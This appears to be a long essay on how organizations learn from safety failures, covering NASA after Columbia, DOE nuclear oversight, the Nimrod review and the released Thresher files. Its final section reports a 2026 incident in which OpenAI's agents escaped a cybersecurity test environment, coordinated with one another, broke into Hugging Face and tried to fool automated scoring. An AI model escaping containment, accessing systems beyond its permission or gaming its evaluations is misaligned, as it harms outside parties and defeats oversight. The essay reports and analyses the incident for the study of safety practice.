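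### The warrant holders and their successors

NASA finally set up an Independent Technical Authority in 2005. The chief engineer held this authority and delegated it to "warrant holders," senior engineers he individually appointed to cover a system, such as the shuttle, or a technical discipline. They controlled requirements and waivers in their areas, and the programs they judged did not fund them. NAVSEA also issues technical warrants to its engineers, so NASA had adopted the Navy's term as well as its principle.

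The Stafford-Covey group reported that August. It judged that NASA had met 12 of the CAIB's 15 conditions for returning to flight. The three NASA had not fully met concerned hardware: preventing debris from the tank, toughening the shuttle against it, and repairing damage in orbit. NASA had finished its plan for a new organization, which was easier than making a tank that did not shed foam. Discovery had already flown in July, and a large piece of foam had come off its tank without hitting the shuttle.

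Seven members of the group added a harsher assessment of NASA's leadership and of how rigorously the agency had done the work. One was William Wegner, Rickover's former deputy at NR. He could contribute what he had learned there about judging an engineering organization without disclosing anything about a reactor.

Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed the new authority in 2005, using a computer simulation of how people, workloads and schedule pressure might affect one another over the years. In some runs the authority won support and kept it. In others it started well but then lost credibility, and waivers piled up. The number of waivers grew only after the risk had risen, so a manager who watched it would get the warning late. The results depended on the team's assumptions about NASA, but they showed a plausible way for the reform to fail.

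The warrant system did not last long enough to test the prediction. Around 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved technical authority into the ordinary engineering management at its centers. Engineering directors there have staff and laboratories, which many warrant holders lacked. But the centers also do much of the programs' work, so a director's organization can have a stake in the technical decisions.

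An early test came in June 2006, when Christopher Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and O'Connor both voted against launching Discovery because foam could still come off one part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But two senior officials were able to object openly, and Griffin, who made the final decision, considered their reasons. During Columbia's last flight, engineers couldn't get their managers to seek photographs of the damaged wing. Griffin's decision was closer to NR's practice than to SUBSAFE's, under which either objection would have stopped the certification.

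NASA now has three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA funds them separately from the programs they oversee, and a disagreement can go up to the administrator. NASA has therefore kept a second line of authority for two decades, though without the separate corps of warrant holders it first set up.

### Whether the lessons lasted

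The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without a loss, which is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Two of the first 113 missions had ended in disaster. At that rate, NASA would still have had about a two in three chance of completing the next 22 without a loss.

NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit. If flights became safer, nobody can separate the effect of those changes from that of the technical authority, because there was no comparable shuttle program that fixed the foam without also changing its organization.

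Culture is even harder to measure. Behavioral Science Technology, a consultancy that NASA hired, surveyed the agency's staff in early 2004. It found that employees believed in safety but that many did not feel comfortable raising concerns with management. Because the survey was taken only a year after the accident, it can serve as a baseline for later ones but can't show whether the reforms changed anything. People who are afraid to speak up may also hold back when they answer a consultant's survey.

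In July 2013, astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet began filling with water during a spacewalk, and he could have drowned. Water had also appeared in his helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed his drink bag. NASA's investigators found that people had come to treat small amounts of water in a helmet as normal. NR's Challenger seminar dealt with the same habit.

NASA handled the troubled test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule well in some ways and badly in others. The capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached. After weeks of argument over whether it was safe enough to bring them home, NASA returned it empty that September. The astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March. When Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced the decision to return Starliner empty, he cited the lost shuttles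 and said that people had not been able to bring information forward in those cases.

This was weaker evidence than it seemed that NASA had learned to listen. The people who objected to the capsule's return with a crew got the result they wanted, but NASA had already launched the astronauts in it. In February 2026, well over a year after the flight, NASA published an investigation that criticized leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware, and it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

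Starliner also tested the reform under conditions the CAIB had not considered. NASA owned the shuttle and wrote its requirements, but Boeing designed and owned Starliner under a fixed-price contract. A NASA engineer with authority over a requirement still needs Boeing's data to tell whether the capsule meets it. NR avoids much of this problem because its laboratories work only for NR.

On balance, NASA kept the structure better than the habits. The technical authorities still exist, and people have used them to object. But investigators, like the CAIB before them, have kept finding managers who explained away warnings. NASA might have had more such cases without the reforms, but to know that, someone would have to compare it with a similar agency that had a similar accident and did not copy the Navy.

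### The nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent federal body that advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the plants that make and dismantle nuclear weapons and at related waste sites. It has no jurisdiction over NR, but it reads NR's yearly public reports, and in the summer of 2003 it also read both volumes of the NASA exchange.

Conway (2003), the board's chairman, wrote to Bowman on 2 September and listed traits he thought worth copying, such as NR's achievable requirements and its practice of updating them with lessons learned. NASA and the Navy had published the second volume seven weeks earlier to help NASA, but because it was unclassified, an agency outside the exchange could use it without permission.

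Beckett and Storm Kauffman, who directed reactor safety and analysis at NR, appeared before the board that month. Beckett warned that NR's lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience, and left the board to decide what it could use.

The board was better placed to decide than NASA had been. Some of its members and technical staff were NR alumni, and former NR people had helped write its 1996 report on technical staffing at nuclear weapons sites. Its vice chairman, A. J. Eggenberger, had worked for 12 years as a contractor to the program, so he could compare Kauffman's account of how NR dealt with its suppliers to what he had seen himself.

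One staff member asked how a headquarters that approves nearly everything avoids becoming a bottleneck. Kauffman answered that NR gives priority to urgent problems from the fleet, and sometimes imposes a stricter limit than necessary until it finishes its analysis. Earlier that year, his colleagues had spent about 36 hours on a circuit problem, restricted how crews operated the plant, and then worked overtime on a permanent repair. He did not identify the circuit, a detail the board did not need.

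NR's representatives at its sites can stop unsafe work. If one of them orders a training reactor shut down because of a safety problem, the reactor cannot restart until the director agrees. Kauffman said such orders were rare because a site would much rather stop the work itself than have NR do it.

Beckett called waivers "an anathema" to his headquarters, which normally refuses them. When a waiver seems justified, NR more often decides that the original requirement was too narrow and broadens it. This makes engineers reconsider the rule instead of collecting exceptions to it, but it also means that a low number of waivers doesn't prove the standards are strict.

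Beckett was also frank about the drawbacks of safety measures. NR's first prototype reactor, in the early 1950s, had so many automatic safety interlocks that it would not stay running, and Rickover had some of them disabled. Beckett told the story to show that people have to balance safety against keeping a reactor usable. An outsider can learn this without knowing which interlocks Rickover disabled, but cannot judge whether he chose the right ones.

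The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons plants, was moving in the opposite direction from NR. It wanted to shift safety oversight from headquarters to field offices and contractors. New contracts would pay more for finishing on schedule and within budget, while NR deliberately gave its laboratories no such bonuses. Although NR was part of the same administration, the other offices learned about its methods partly through a NASA report and a public hearing.

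The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board unanimously approved *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* on 21 May 2004, after eight public hearings. The board worried that the Department of Energy was reducing central oversight and losing technical knowledge at the top. As an example of what could go wrong, it described a fire at the Rocky Flats site in Colorado, in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. To save time, people there had used a generic procedure instead of one written for the specific hazards. The cleanup had been going well, and managers had apparently grown complacent.

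The board asked the department to give a central, technically competent authority control over nuclear safety requirements and waivers, and to delegate oversight to field offices and contractors only after showing that the necessary expertise was in place. It also wanted an unbroken line of responsibility from the secretary to each site, and told the department to learn from NR.

How the board published its recommendation is a small example of how to share safety advice about secret work. The board wrote the advice so that it could be released, and the department that owned the secrets only had to check it. Conway wrote that the board believed the text contained nothing classified. He asked the department to check it for information restricted under the Atomic Energy Act and then put it in public reading rooms. The recommendation appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official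 journal, on 7 June, 17 days after the vote. It was much easier to clear than a recommendation about how a particular weapon might detonate by accident would have been, because it concerned who should make decisions.

The board also explained its reasoning in a technical report, *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004), which compared two schools of thought about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and react too fast for people to intervene. Researchers at Berkeley who watched aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic controllers at work concluded that good management can prevent most such accidents. Matthews and colleagues concluded that on either view an organization needs a strong safety system and active managers,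 though these may not be enough.

They were especially concerned about what organizational scholar Scott Snook calls "practical drift." Safety rules are written for the worst case, but most working days are nowhere near it, so workers find easier ways of doing the job that work well until conditions turn dangerous. The 1980s reviews of SUBSAFE found a similar problem, in that people had begun treating standards as goals rather than requirements.

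The report suggested that the department separate its role as the authority on nuclear safety from its role as the manager of weapons programs. Here too the reformers praised NR but recommended a structure more like SUBSAFE's. This was probably sensible, because NR's combined model depends on an expert director who serves for eight years, and a Secretary of Energy is seldom a nuclear engineer and rarely stays that long.

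The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation in July 2004. Its plan committed it to creating Central Technical Authorities with, in the words of its cover letter, "a strong and active role in assuring safety." It had also agreed to learn from the Columbia accident and from Davis-Besse, a commercial power plant where corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005) reminded a new secretary of this in February, and by June the department had revised the plan. In August the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005) accepted the revised plan with a condition. The board welcomed the added detail about the technical authorities and about an office for nuclear safety research.

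The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan to Improve Oversight of Nuclear Operations* (2006) was the plan's second revision, and the department updated it again in 2011. The board closed the recommendation on 1 May 2014, almost exactly ten years after issuing it. It had still not fully verified one component, the government's own capability to assure safety, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014). The board required the department to report on that capability within six months.

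The unverified component was central to what the board wanted. The department could create an authority by signing a plan, but it needed experienced engineers to make that authority effective. The board credited its recommendation with reviving the department's existing safety management system. That was a real result, but it does not show that the weapons plants had become as good as NR at catching their mistakes.

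### Britain's Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the causes for the British government and published his report in October 2009. He found that the organizations responsible for the aircraft had done a very poor job of preparing its safety case, a written argument that it was safe to fly. They had assumed the plane was safe because it had a long record of safe flying, and had treated much of the work as paperwork.

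He also blamed years of cuts and reorganization, which had distracted the Ministry of Defence from airworthiness. He compared the loss in detail with Columbia and found a dozen close parallels. This comparison is the clearest link between the Navy's example and the review, since the CAIB had used NR and SUBSAFE to show what NASA lacked. The review could draw on the CAIB's account of NASA's organization because it had been published in full.

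The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 as an independent regulator inside the department. It also made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft they operate. This combines an independent check like SUBSAFE's with the personal responsibility Rickover insisted on. As with NASA, a period without a similar accident would not prove that the regulator had prevented one.

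### What each recipient copied

| Recipient | Structure | Procedure | Training and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Technical authority outside the programs, first through warrant holders and then through center engineers | Formal dissent, and a review of the shuttle's waivers | Managers attended NR's Challenger seminar; a former NR deputy director served on the task group |
| Energy Department | Central Technical Authorities | Conditions to meet before delegating oversight | Expertise still not fully verified in 2014 |
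| British Ministry of Defence | Independent regulator within the ministry | New airworthiness regulations | Named duty holders, personally responsible for safety |

All three changed their structure, which is the easiest thing for a legislator or an inquiry to ask for and check, but none adopted Naval Reactors' way of choosing and keeping its engineers. That would have taken decades, and NASA and the Energy Department could not have done it while also trying to fly shuttles or run weapons plants.

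The arguments over the American reforms were about authority, money, schedules and expertise. NASA and the Energy Department had plenty of unclassified advice but found it hard to put into practice. NASA could decide who should approve a waiver without knowing a submarine's design pressure, and the Energy Department could learn why NR avoids paying bonuses for speed without seeing a reactor core. Secrecy would have mattered more if they had wanted to copy NR's technical requirements.

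## 2020 onward: What the released Thresher files added

The Navy based SUBSAFE on an explanation of why Thresher sank, and Sullivan gave Congress the same explanation in 2003. Outsiders had to take much of it on trust because most of the evidence was secret. Because of a lawsuit, the Navy began releasing the files in 2020. They support nearly all the repairs the Navy made, but they don't establish what failed first.

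### The lawsuit and the releases

The Navy once planned to publish the Thresher records itself. In April 1998 it began a review to release information "whenever possible," according to Eatinger (2020), in *Fifty-Seven Years Later*. By February 2012 it had declassified up to 75 percent of the records, but it then decided not to publish them. Anyone who wanted them would have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

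James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a Thresher-class submarine, asked the Navy for the Thresher files in April 2019, with Robert Eatinger as his lawyer. The Navy refused to speed up the request and missed the deadline for answering his appeal, so he sued on 5 July. Eatinger's complaint in *Bryant v Dept of Navy* (2019) says the Navy had already put redacted parts of the court of inquiry's report online, but had included only 19 of about 1,700 pages of testimony, although reporters had heard more than that in open session.

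Judge Trevor McFadden ruled for Bryant on 10 February 2020, according to FEDweek's *Over 50 Years Later, Judge Orders Release of Nuclear Sub Disaster Documents*. He told the Navy to review 300 pages a month and to start releasing documents by 15 May. The first batch appeared on 23 September.

The Navy released more files almost every month after that. NR-HA's catalog of the releases, U.S. Navy's *1963* (2020), dates the release of the last of the inquiry's twelve volumes to 31 October 2021. The Navy then released 647 photographs of the wreckage and, in March 2022, a summary of what it had done about the court's recommendations. In August 2022 it began releasing NR's own papers. These include Naval Reactors' *1963* (2022), an "off-the-record" memo about brazed joints that NR wrote nine days after the sinking. By April 2023 the Navy had released more than 4,000 pages.

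The Navy also removed a good deal from the files. When the releases began, it said it had to withhold sensitive military information and respect the privacy of the crew and their relatives. The censors marked each gap in the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) with its legal basis. They removed some passages as classified and others under a law that protects military technical data, and they hid many witnesses' names for privacy.

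Many of the redactions are numbers. The files show that the shipyard generally tested piping at 150 percent of its working pressure, but they omit the test pressure for pipes open to the sea. The Press Herald reported that the Navy also removed the submarine's test depth, although naval historians had long put it at 1,300 feet.

### Joints, pumps and frozen air

The pipe-joint inspections look worse in the full record than in Sullivan's summary. The court found that the yard chose to stop after testing 145 old joints. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships had written that joint failures made an inspection program urgent, and had told the yard to keep at least one ultrasonic team on Thresher throughout its stay. On 4 December, four months before Thresher left, the yard decided not to strip the insulation from more pipes to test their joints.

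The yard's commander and Thresher's captain knew of the decision, but the yard told neither the bureau nor anyone above the captain in the operational chain. It also had not reported that 22.5 percent of the tested joints on another submarine, USS Skipjack, had failed. The president of the court asked Captain John Guerry, the yard's production officer, whether Skipjack's results had made managers there worry about Thresher, and Guerry said he didn't believe they had.

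Bryant's research team reported in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that some experienced officers thought a joint must be sound if it had survived about 40 dives to test depth, explosive shock tests and a pressure test. But joints on other submarines had failed after passing pressure tests.

Guerry also said that recording each joint on Thresher had slowed his people down. On Skipjack they had tested more joints but had not recorded which ones. SUBSAFE later required both the test and the record, which meant accepting the kind of delay Guerry described.

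The testimony also describes how officers decided to run the reactor's coolant pumps. These pumps carry heat away from the core, and if they stop, the reactor automatically shuts down, or scrams. At a meeting before Thresher's first sea trials in 1961, officers chose to run the pumps at high speed during deep dives so that the submarine could accelerate quickly to safety. Rickover attended and agreed. The battery could power the pumps at low speed, but high speed required generators driven by the reactor's steam. If the generators failed, pumps running at high speed would stop and the submarine would lose its engines as well. The Navy advised crews to use low speed on deep dives only after Thresher was lost.

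Thresher's restart procedure made a shutdown more dangerous. It required the crew to cut off steam to the engine room, even though a reactor keeps producing heat for a while after a scram. Rickover testified that this heat could have made enough steam to drive the submarine to the surface. NR had already developed a procedure for using this residual heat, and at least one submarine, USS George Washington, reportedly had a version. NR approved it for general use only after Thresher sank. Bryant's team has found nothing in the released papers to explain the delay. Rickover denied that he put the reactor's safety ahead of the crew's.

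Without its engines, Thresher had to rely on compressed air to surface. Before the sinking, the Navy had tested such systems for only a few seconds at shallow depth. The court ordered a longer test on a sister submarine, USS Tinosa, and ice formed on small strainers in the air pipes. The strainers were meant to keep dirt out of the valves, and Thresher's crew had checked before the trials that theirs were in place.

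Accounts of the Tinosa test differ. The court wrote that ice blocked and ruptured the strainers in about 30 seconds. According to an earlier article by Bryant's team for the U.S. Naval Institute (2020), Zack Pate, who supervised the test, remembered the air stopping and starting for six minutes and delivering a tenth of what the designers intended. By either account, the air system could not have saved a heavy submarine.

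### The sounds heard during the search

In July 2021 the files briefly raised a new question about how long Thresher's crew had survived. They included a report from USS Seawolf, which had joined the search the day after the sinking. Seawolf's crew recorded 37 sonar pings that they attributed to Thresher, along with what sounded like banging on metal. The War Zone's *USS Thresher's Crew May Have Survived Many Hours After Its Disappearance* reported that some of the men might have been alive long after the official time of the hull's collapse.

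Readers soon objected, and the outlet added an update. The 1963 investigators had concluded that none of the signals could have come from people. Bruce Rule, an acoustic analyst who had testified to the court, said that Seawolf's crew had mistaken the noise of the other search ships for signals from Thresher. The court also had the report, since the index in the U.S. Navy's first release lists it as an exhibit. The episode showed how easily raw evidence can mislead people who read it without the investigators' assessment, though it did not show that secrecy was necessary.

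### Flooding or electrical failure

The Navy still stands by the court's conclusion that the loss probably began with flooding, a spokesperson said in a report carried by The Independent. The evidence for flooding is circumstantial but substantial. Brazed joints like Thresher's had failed seriously on several submarines, and Thresher's electrical switchboards were not fully protected from spray. Less than five months before the loss, its captain wrote that he considered salt-water flooding near test depth the most dangerous condition aboard.

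Rule thinks an electrical failure came first. He was the analysis officer at the Navy center that examined recordings from underwater microphones, and he used those recordings to reconstruct the sequence of events. He described it in a letter that USSVI, a submarine veterans' group, circulated as *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*.

| Time on 10 April 1963 | Rule's reconstruction |
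|---|---|
| 9:09 | The main electrical supply becomes unstable |
| Just before 9:10 | The crew tries to blow the ballast tanks |
| 9:11 | The supply fails, the coolant pumps stop and the reactor shuts down |
| 9:13 | Thresher reports minor difficulties, and a second attempt to blow soon follows |
| 9:18 | The hull collapses at about 2,400 feet |

Rule argues that a jet of seawater at that depth would have been deafening. The court had tested such a jet on electronic equipment in a dry dock and noted its "tremendous force, spray, fog and noise." A crew facing such a jet would hardly have reported minor difficulties, and Rule doubts they could have used the underwater telephone. The microphones also didn't pick up the ringing he would expect from a flooding hull, though they had recorded it from another submarine 25 times as far away.

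This is a good argument against a large flood, but a weaker one against a modest leak. In Rule's timeline, the crew tried to blow the tanks about a minute before the electrical supply failed, so something was already wrong. Rule infers that they had already lost propulsion, but a leak or a submarine that was too heavy might also explain the attempt.

The court did not fully accept Rule's evidence. It wrote that the pumps had "either stopped or were slowed," and if they had only slowed, the reactor might have kept running. NR was more skeptical. Bryant's team cites an official historian's account that Rickover's staff found the acoustic evidence very weak and confronted experts who had supported Rule under oath. The experts then signed statements changing their testimony. Rule says NR pressured them.

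NR had a stake in which failure came first. If a pipe joint failed first, most of the blame falls on the shipyard and the Bureau of Ships, but if the power did, NR has to explain the pump speed and the steam procedure. That stake does not make NR's technical criticism wrong, but it is a reason to want independent analysts to examine the recording.

They can't do so from the released files, because the chart that Rule used to brief the court is missing. Bryant's team wrote in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Navy released a different chart in November 2021, which came from the same set of microphones but covered the wrong direction. Rule said it was not the chart he had analyzed.

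Bryant's team takes a position between the other two. It agrees with Rule that there was no major flood, but estimates that Thresher was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it passed 1,300 feet, perhaps because it was leaking and the crew had not pumped out enough water. When the generators and pumps stopped, the submarine could neither drive upward nor blow its tanks. In this account, leaks from the bad joints may still have contributed, even if no joint burst.

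### Whether the safety lesson depended on the cause

In all of these accounts, Thresher ends up too heavy, without propulsion and unable to blow its tanks. SUBSAFE deals with recovery as well as flooding, so much of the program is useful whichever account is correct.

| Change after the loss | If a pipe burst first | If the power failed first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and recording pipe joints | Could have prevented the flood | Could have reduced leaks, but not prevented the power failure |
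| Central controls for seawater valves | Could have limited the flood | Little help unless there was also a leak |
| Better emergency blow system | A way to surface | A way to surface |
| Low pump speed on deep dives (reactor side) | Might have kept the engines running | Might have prevented the shutdown |
| Using leftover reactor heat for propulsion (reactor side) | A few minutes of power | A few minutes of power |

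Inspecting joints is justified even if the Navy is wrong about why Thresher sank. More than a fifth of the joints tested on Skipjack and on USS Sculpin failed, and USS Barbel had already flooded when a joint gave way during a dive. Bryant, who rejects the official cause, also thinks SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss. His team points out that the court struggled to establish whether the yard had properly tested one of the seawater systems, which a SUBSAFE work package would have recorded.

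If Rule is right, though, the first failure was in an electrical system that SUBSAFE does not certify. Sullivan told Congress that other programs regulate reactor safety, and he described the reactor shutdown as a result of the flooding. He mentioned deficient operating procedures, but his account of what the Navy thought had happened left out the pump speed and the steam cut-off. NASA could therefore learn a lot from him about documenting pipe work, but much less about a reactor procedure that left a crew without propulsion in an emergency.

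That lesson is useful to anyone who designs automatic protection, and Sullivan could have explained it without giving a pressure or a pump speed. Beckett's story about the prototype with too many interlocks, in which nobody died, made a related point.

### Did secrecy do any harm?

The best defense of the Navy is that its engineers had the evidence and fixed the submarines, and NR changed the reactor procedure, all without telling the public how deep Thresher could dive, which an enemy would have wanted to know. Eatinger said the Navy's only stated reason for secrecy was the need to protect its submariners, according to The Columbian's *Retired captain brings Navy’s worst sub disaster back to the surface*. The released files have not exposed a scandal either, as Newser reported in *In Deadliest US Sub Tragedy, 'No Cover-Up' Is Found*.

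This defense works well for the repairs but less well for teaching, even inside the Navy. USNI News' *Panel* (2021) reported that Bryant said at a panel in March 2021 that submarine safety instructors could now take the record home, read it and use it in the classroom. That had been much harder for almost 60 years.

Secrecy also made the official cause hard to question. Before he sued, Bryant wrote an article on the development of deep-diving submarines for a submariners' journal, which sent it to the Navy. An officer told him it contained classified information and NNPI but would not say where. Bryant had to guess what to cut before resubmitting it for review.

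The court warned in 1963 against treating its explanation as settled, since "conjecture may be stretched too far and become accepted as fact." It urged others, especially the crews of similar submarines, to keep studying the loss. People with clearances could do that, but outside specialists could not test the acoustic evidence while the witnesses' memories were fresh. Rule believed that the Office of Naval Intelligence still had a copy of the original recording in March 2007. The Navy's review was then in its ninth year, and Bryant filed his request twelve years later.

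## 2025–2026: AI incident reports and plans for a state AGI project

Outside specialists waited 57 years to see most of the evidence about Thresher. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on an attack by its own AI agents, which are models that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks. The report came about six weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' records. Like the Navy, OpenAI had to explain a failure without revealing the technology behind it, though it was protecting trade secrets rather than military ones.

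### Warnings before the attack

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's staff had noticed trouble three times before that, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July another alert led responders to an internal server that the agents had taken over. They took the server offline and tightened some controls, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days later.

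Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response. It also said its incident-response leaders had not yet understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

NR would probably have treated the June and July alerts as near misses and looked for a root cause. OpenAI's responders closed the route they had found, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out and found another one.

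OpenAI didn't discover the attack on its own. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to evidence that matched Hugging Face's findings, and on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

That would have been much harder if the agents had belonged to a classified project. Hugging Face would not have known whom to ask, and the project's staff might have needed permission to admit that the project existed.

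### Who learned what, and when

| Recipient | What it received | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog, which makes the software on the affected server | A report of a flaw the agents had used | 6 July |
| Hugging Face | Word that OpenAI's agents were probably involved | 20 July |
| The public | A short notice | 21 July |
| The Black Hat security conference | A talk, with examples of the agents' messages | 5 August |
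| Three outside researchers | Agents' records and conversations with staff | 29 July to 16 August |
| The public | A report by OpenAI and another by the outside researchers | 26 August |

JFrog needed the technical details first because it could repair the software for all its customers. The public could wait for a fuller account. OpenAI (2026) updated its initial notice on 29 July to say that an outside review was under way.

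The reviewers were two people from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

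The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the model that had done most of the damage because OpenAI had locked it away. They therefore needed to know whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts.

By their second visit, the reviewers could test this because they had both about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a separate record of the messages that agents had sent one another. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

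OpenAI then gave the reviewers about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, and explained the simple search rule it had used to find them. This time METR matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent, though for six of the 99 it could not find the exact action that produced the message.

A cleared inspector could run the same test on secret records and publish the result without quoting the records. At one of NR's prototype reactors, for example, the inspector could pick unusual events from the reactor logs and look for the matching incident reports. The public would then know how complete the inspector's evidence was, as well as what the inspector concluded.

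The review had a weakness that a review of a secret project would probably share. Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a small part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they had lied but could not rule it out. If classified records could not leave the building, outside reviewers might have to use the project's own models to read them.

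### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, which OpenAI limited to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The review therefore did not cover the trouble in May. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs.

The review also excluded the question of how training had produced the agents' behavior, a question METR had just argued should be central. In a blog post that The Decoder reported on, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones to find out what motives had driven the misbehavior and how those motives had arisen. Ideally, METR said, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

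METR could answer the question about motives. The transcripts indicated that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the test answers, as early reports had assumed. The correction mattered because a developer that believed the early reports might concentrate on hiding its answer keys and leave the scoring system exposed. But METR could not tell other developers what to change in their training.

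OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty. METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such. OpenAI cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response.

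METR had some protection against misleading cuts. A statement at the front of its report says that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but it tells them more than redactions alone would, because the reviewers had seen the missing material and could have declined to make the statement.

METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relations with AI companies and worried that a report critical of OpenAI would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It said this worry had affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. The pressure could be greater in a state project, where a reviewer who lost the project's trust might have no other way to study the most advanced models.

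OpenAI's report was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for METR's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained no code. It also included none of the messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat three weeks earlier. OpenAI hid the name of one affected company, calling it "Organization 1." Hugging Face's technical account, published on 29 July, was a few pages shorter than OpenAI's but included code and evidence from its systems.

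METR's report filled one of these gaps by describing the instructions in general terms. The agents were told to solve each task only in the intended way and warned that any other approach would fail.

### What other developers could learn

Even with these omissions, the reports contained several lessons other developers could use, including one about the test itself. According to METR, ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets might be impossible to break in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked hardest for ways to cheat. OpenAI had seen the same behavior in May, when an agent tried to get around a block on files it needed. Another company could check its own tests for impossible tasks without knowing anything about OpenAI's models.

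OpenAI also described what was wrong with its response to alerts. It planned to define which behavior staff must report to more senior people, which teams must take part, and who can stop a test. NR sorts its problems by seriousness for much the same reason, and SUBSAFE clearly defines who can stop a certification. In August 2026 OpenAI was still writing its rules, so it had no evidence yet that they worked.

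The lesson about training was less complete. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and warned that persistence can make bad behavior worse. Other developers can learn from this which kinds of training to examine, but not how much of that training is too much.

The reviewers agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published four weeks later. During that time they sent OpenAI several drafts, and OpenAI returned comments and redactions. NASA was about as quick in 2003, when it published its volume on NR 32 days after the last classified discussion in June. Both cases suggest that a careful release can take weeks instead of years when the organization that owns the secrets wants it to happen, whereas Bryant had to sue the Navy because it did not want a release.

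OpenAI mostly controlled what it released and when. Hugging Face's announcement had already made part of the story public, which probably made it harder for OpenAI to say nothing. If a failure had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, people outside the company might not have seen it.

### What governments have set up

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Trump as saying the companies "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People." The accord is voluntary, so it does not legally require them to disclose an incident to anyone. An auditor might learn of an incident, but other developers would benefit only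 if the auditor or the company shared the lesson.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Reuters reported. Governments could use a private channel to share warnings that neither wants to publish. It is less useful for spreading lessons among developers, because a government has to hear about a failure and decide to tell its rival. The channel also depends on political will, and Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping, China's president, on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

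On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, among others. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

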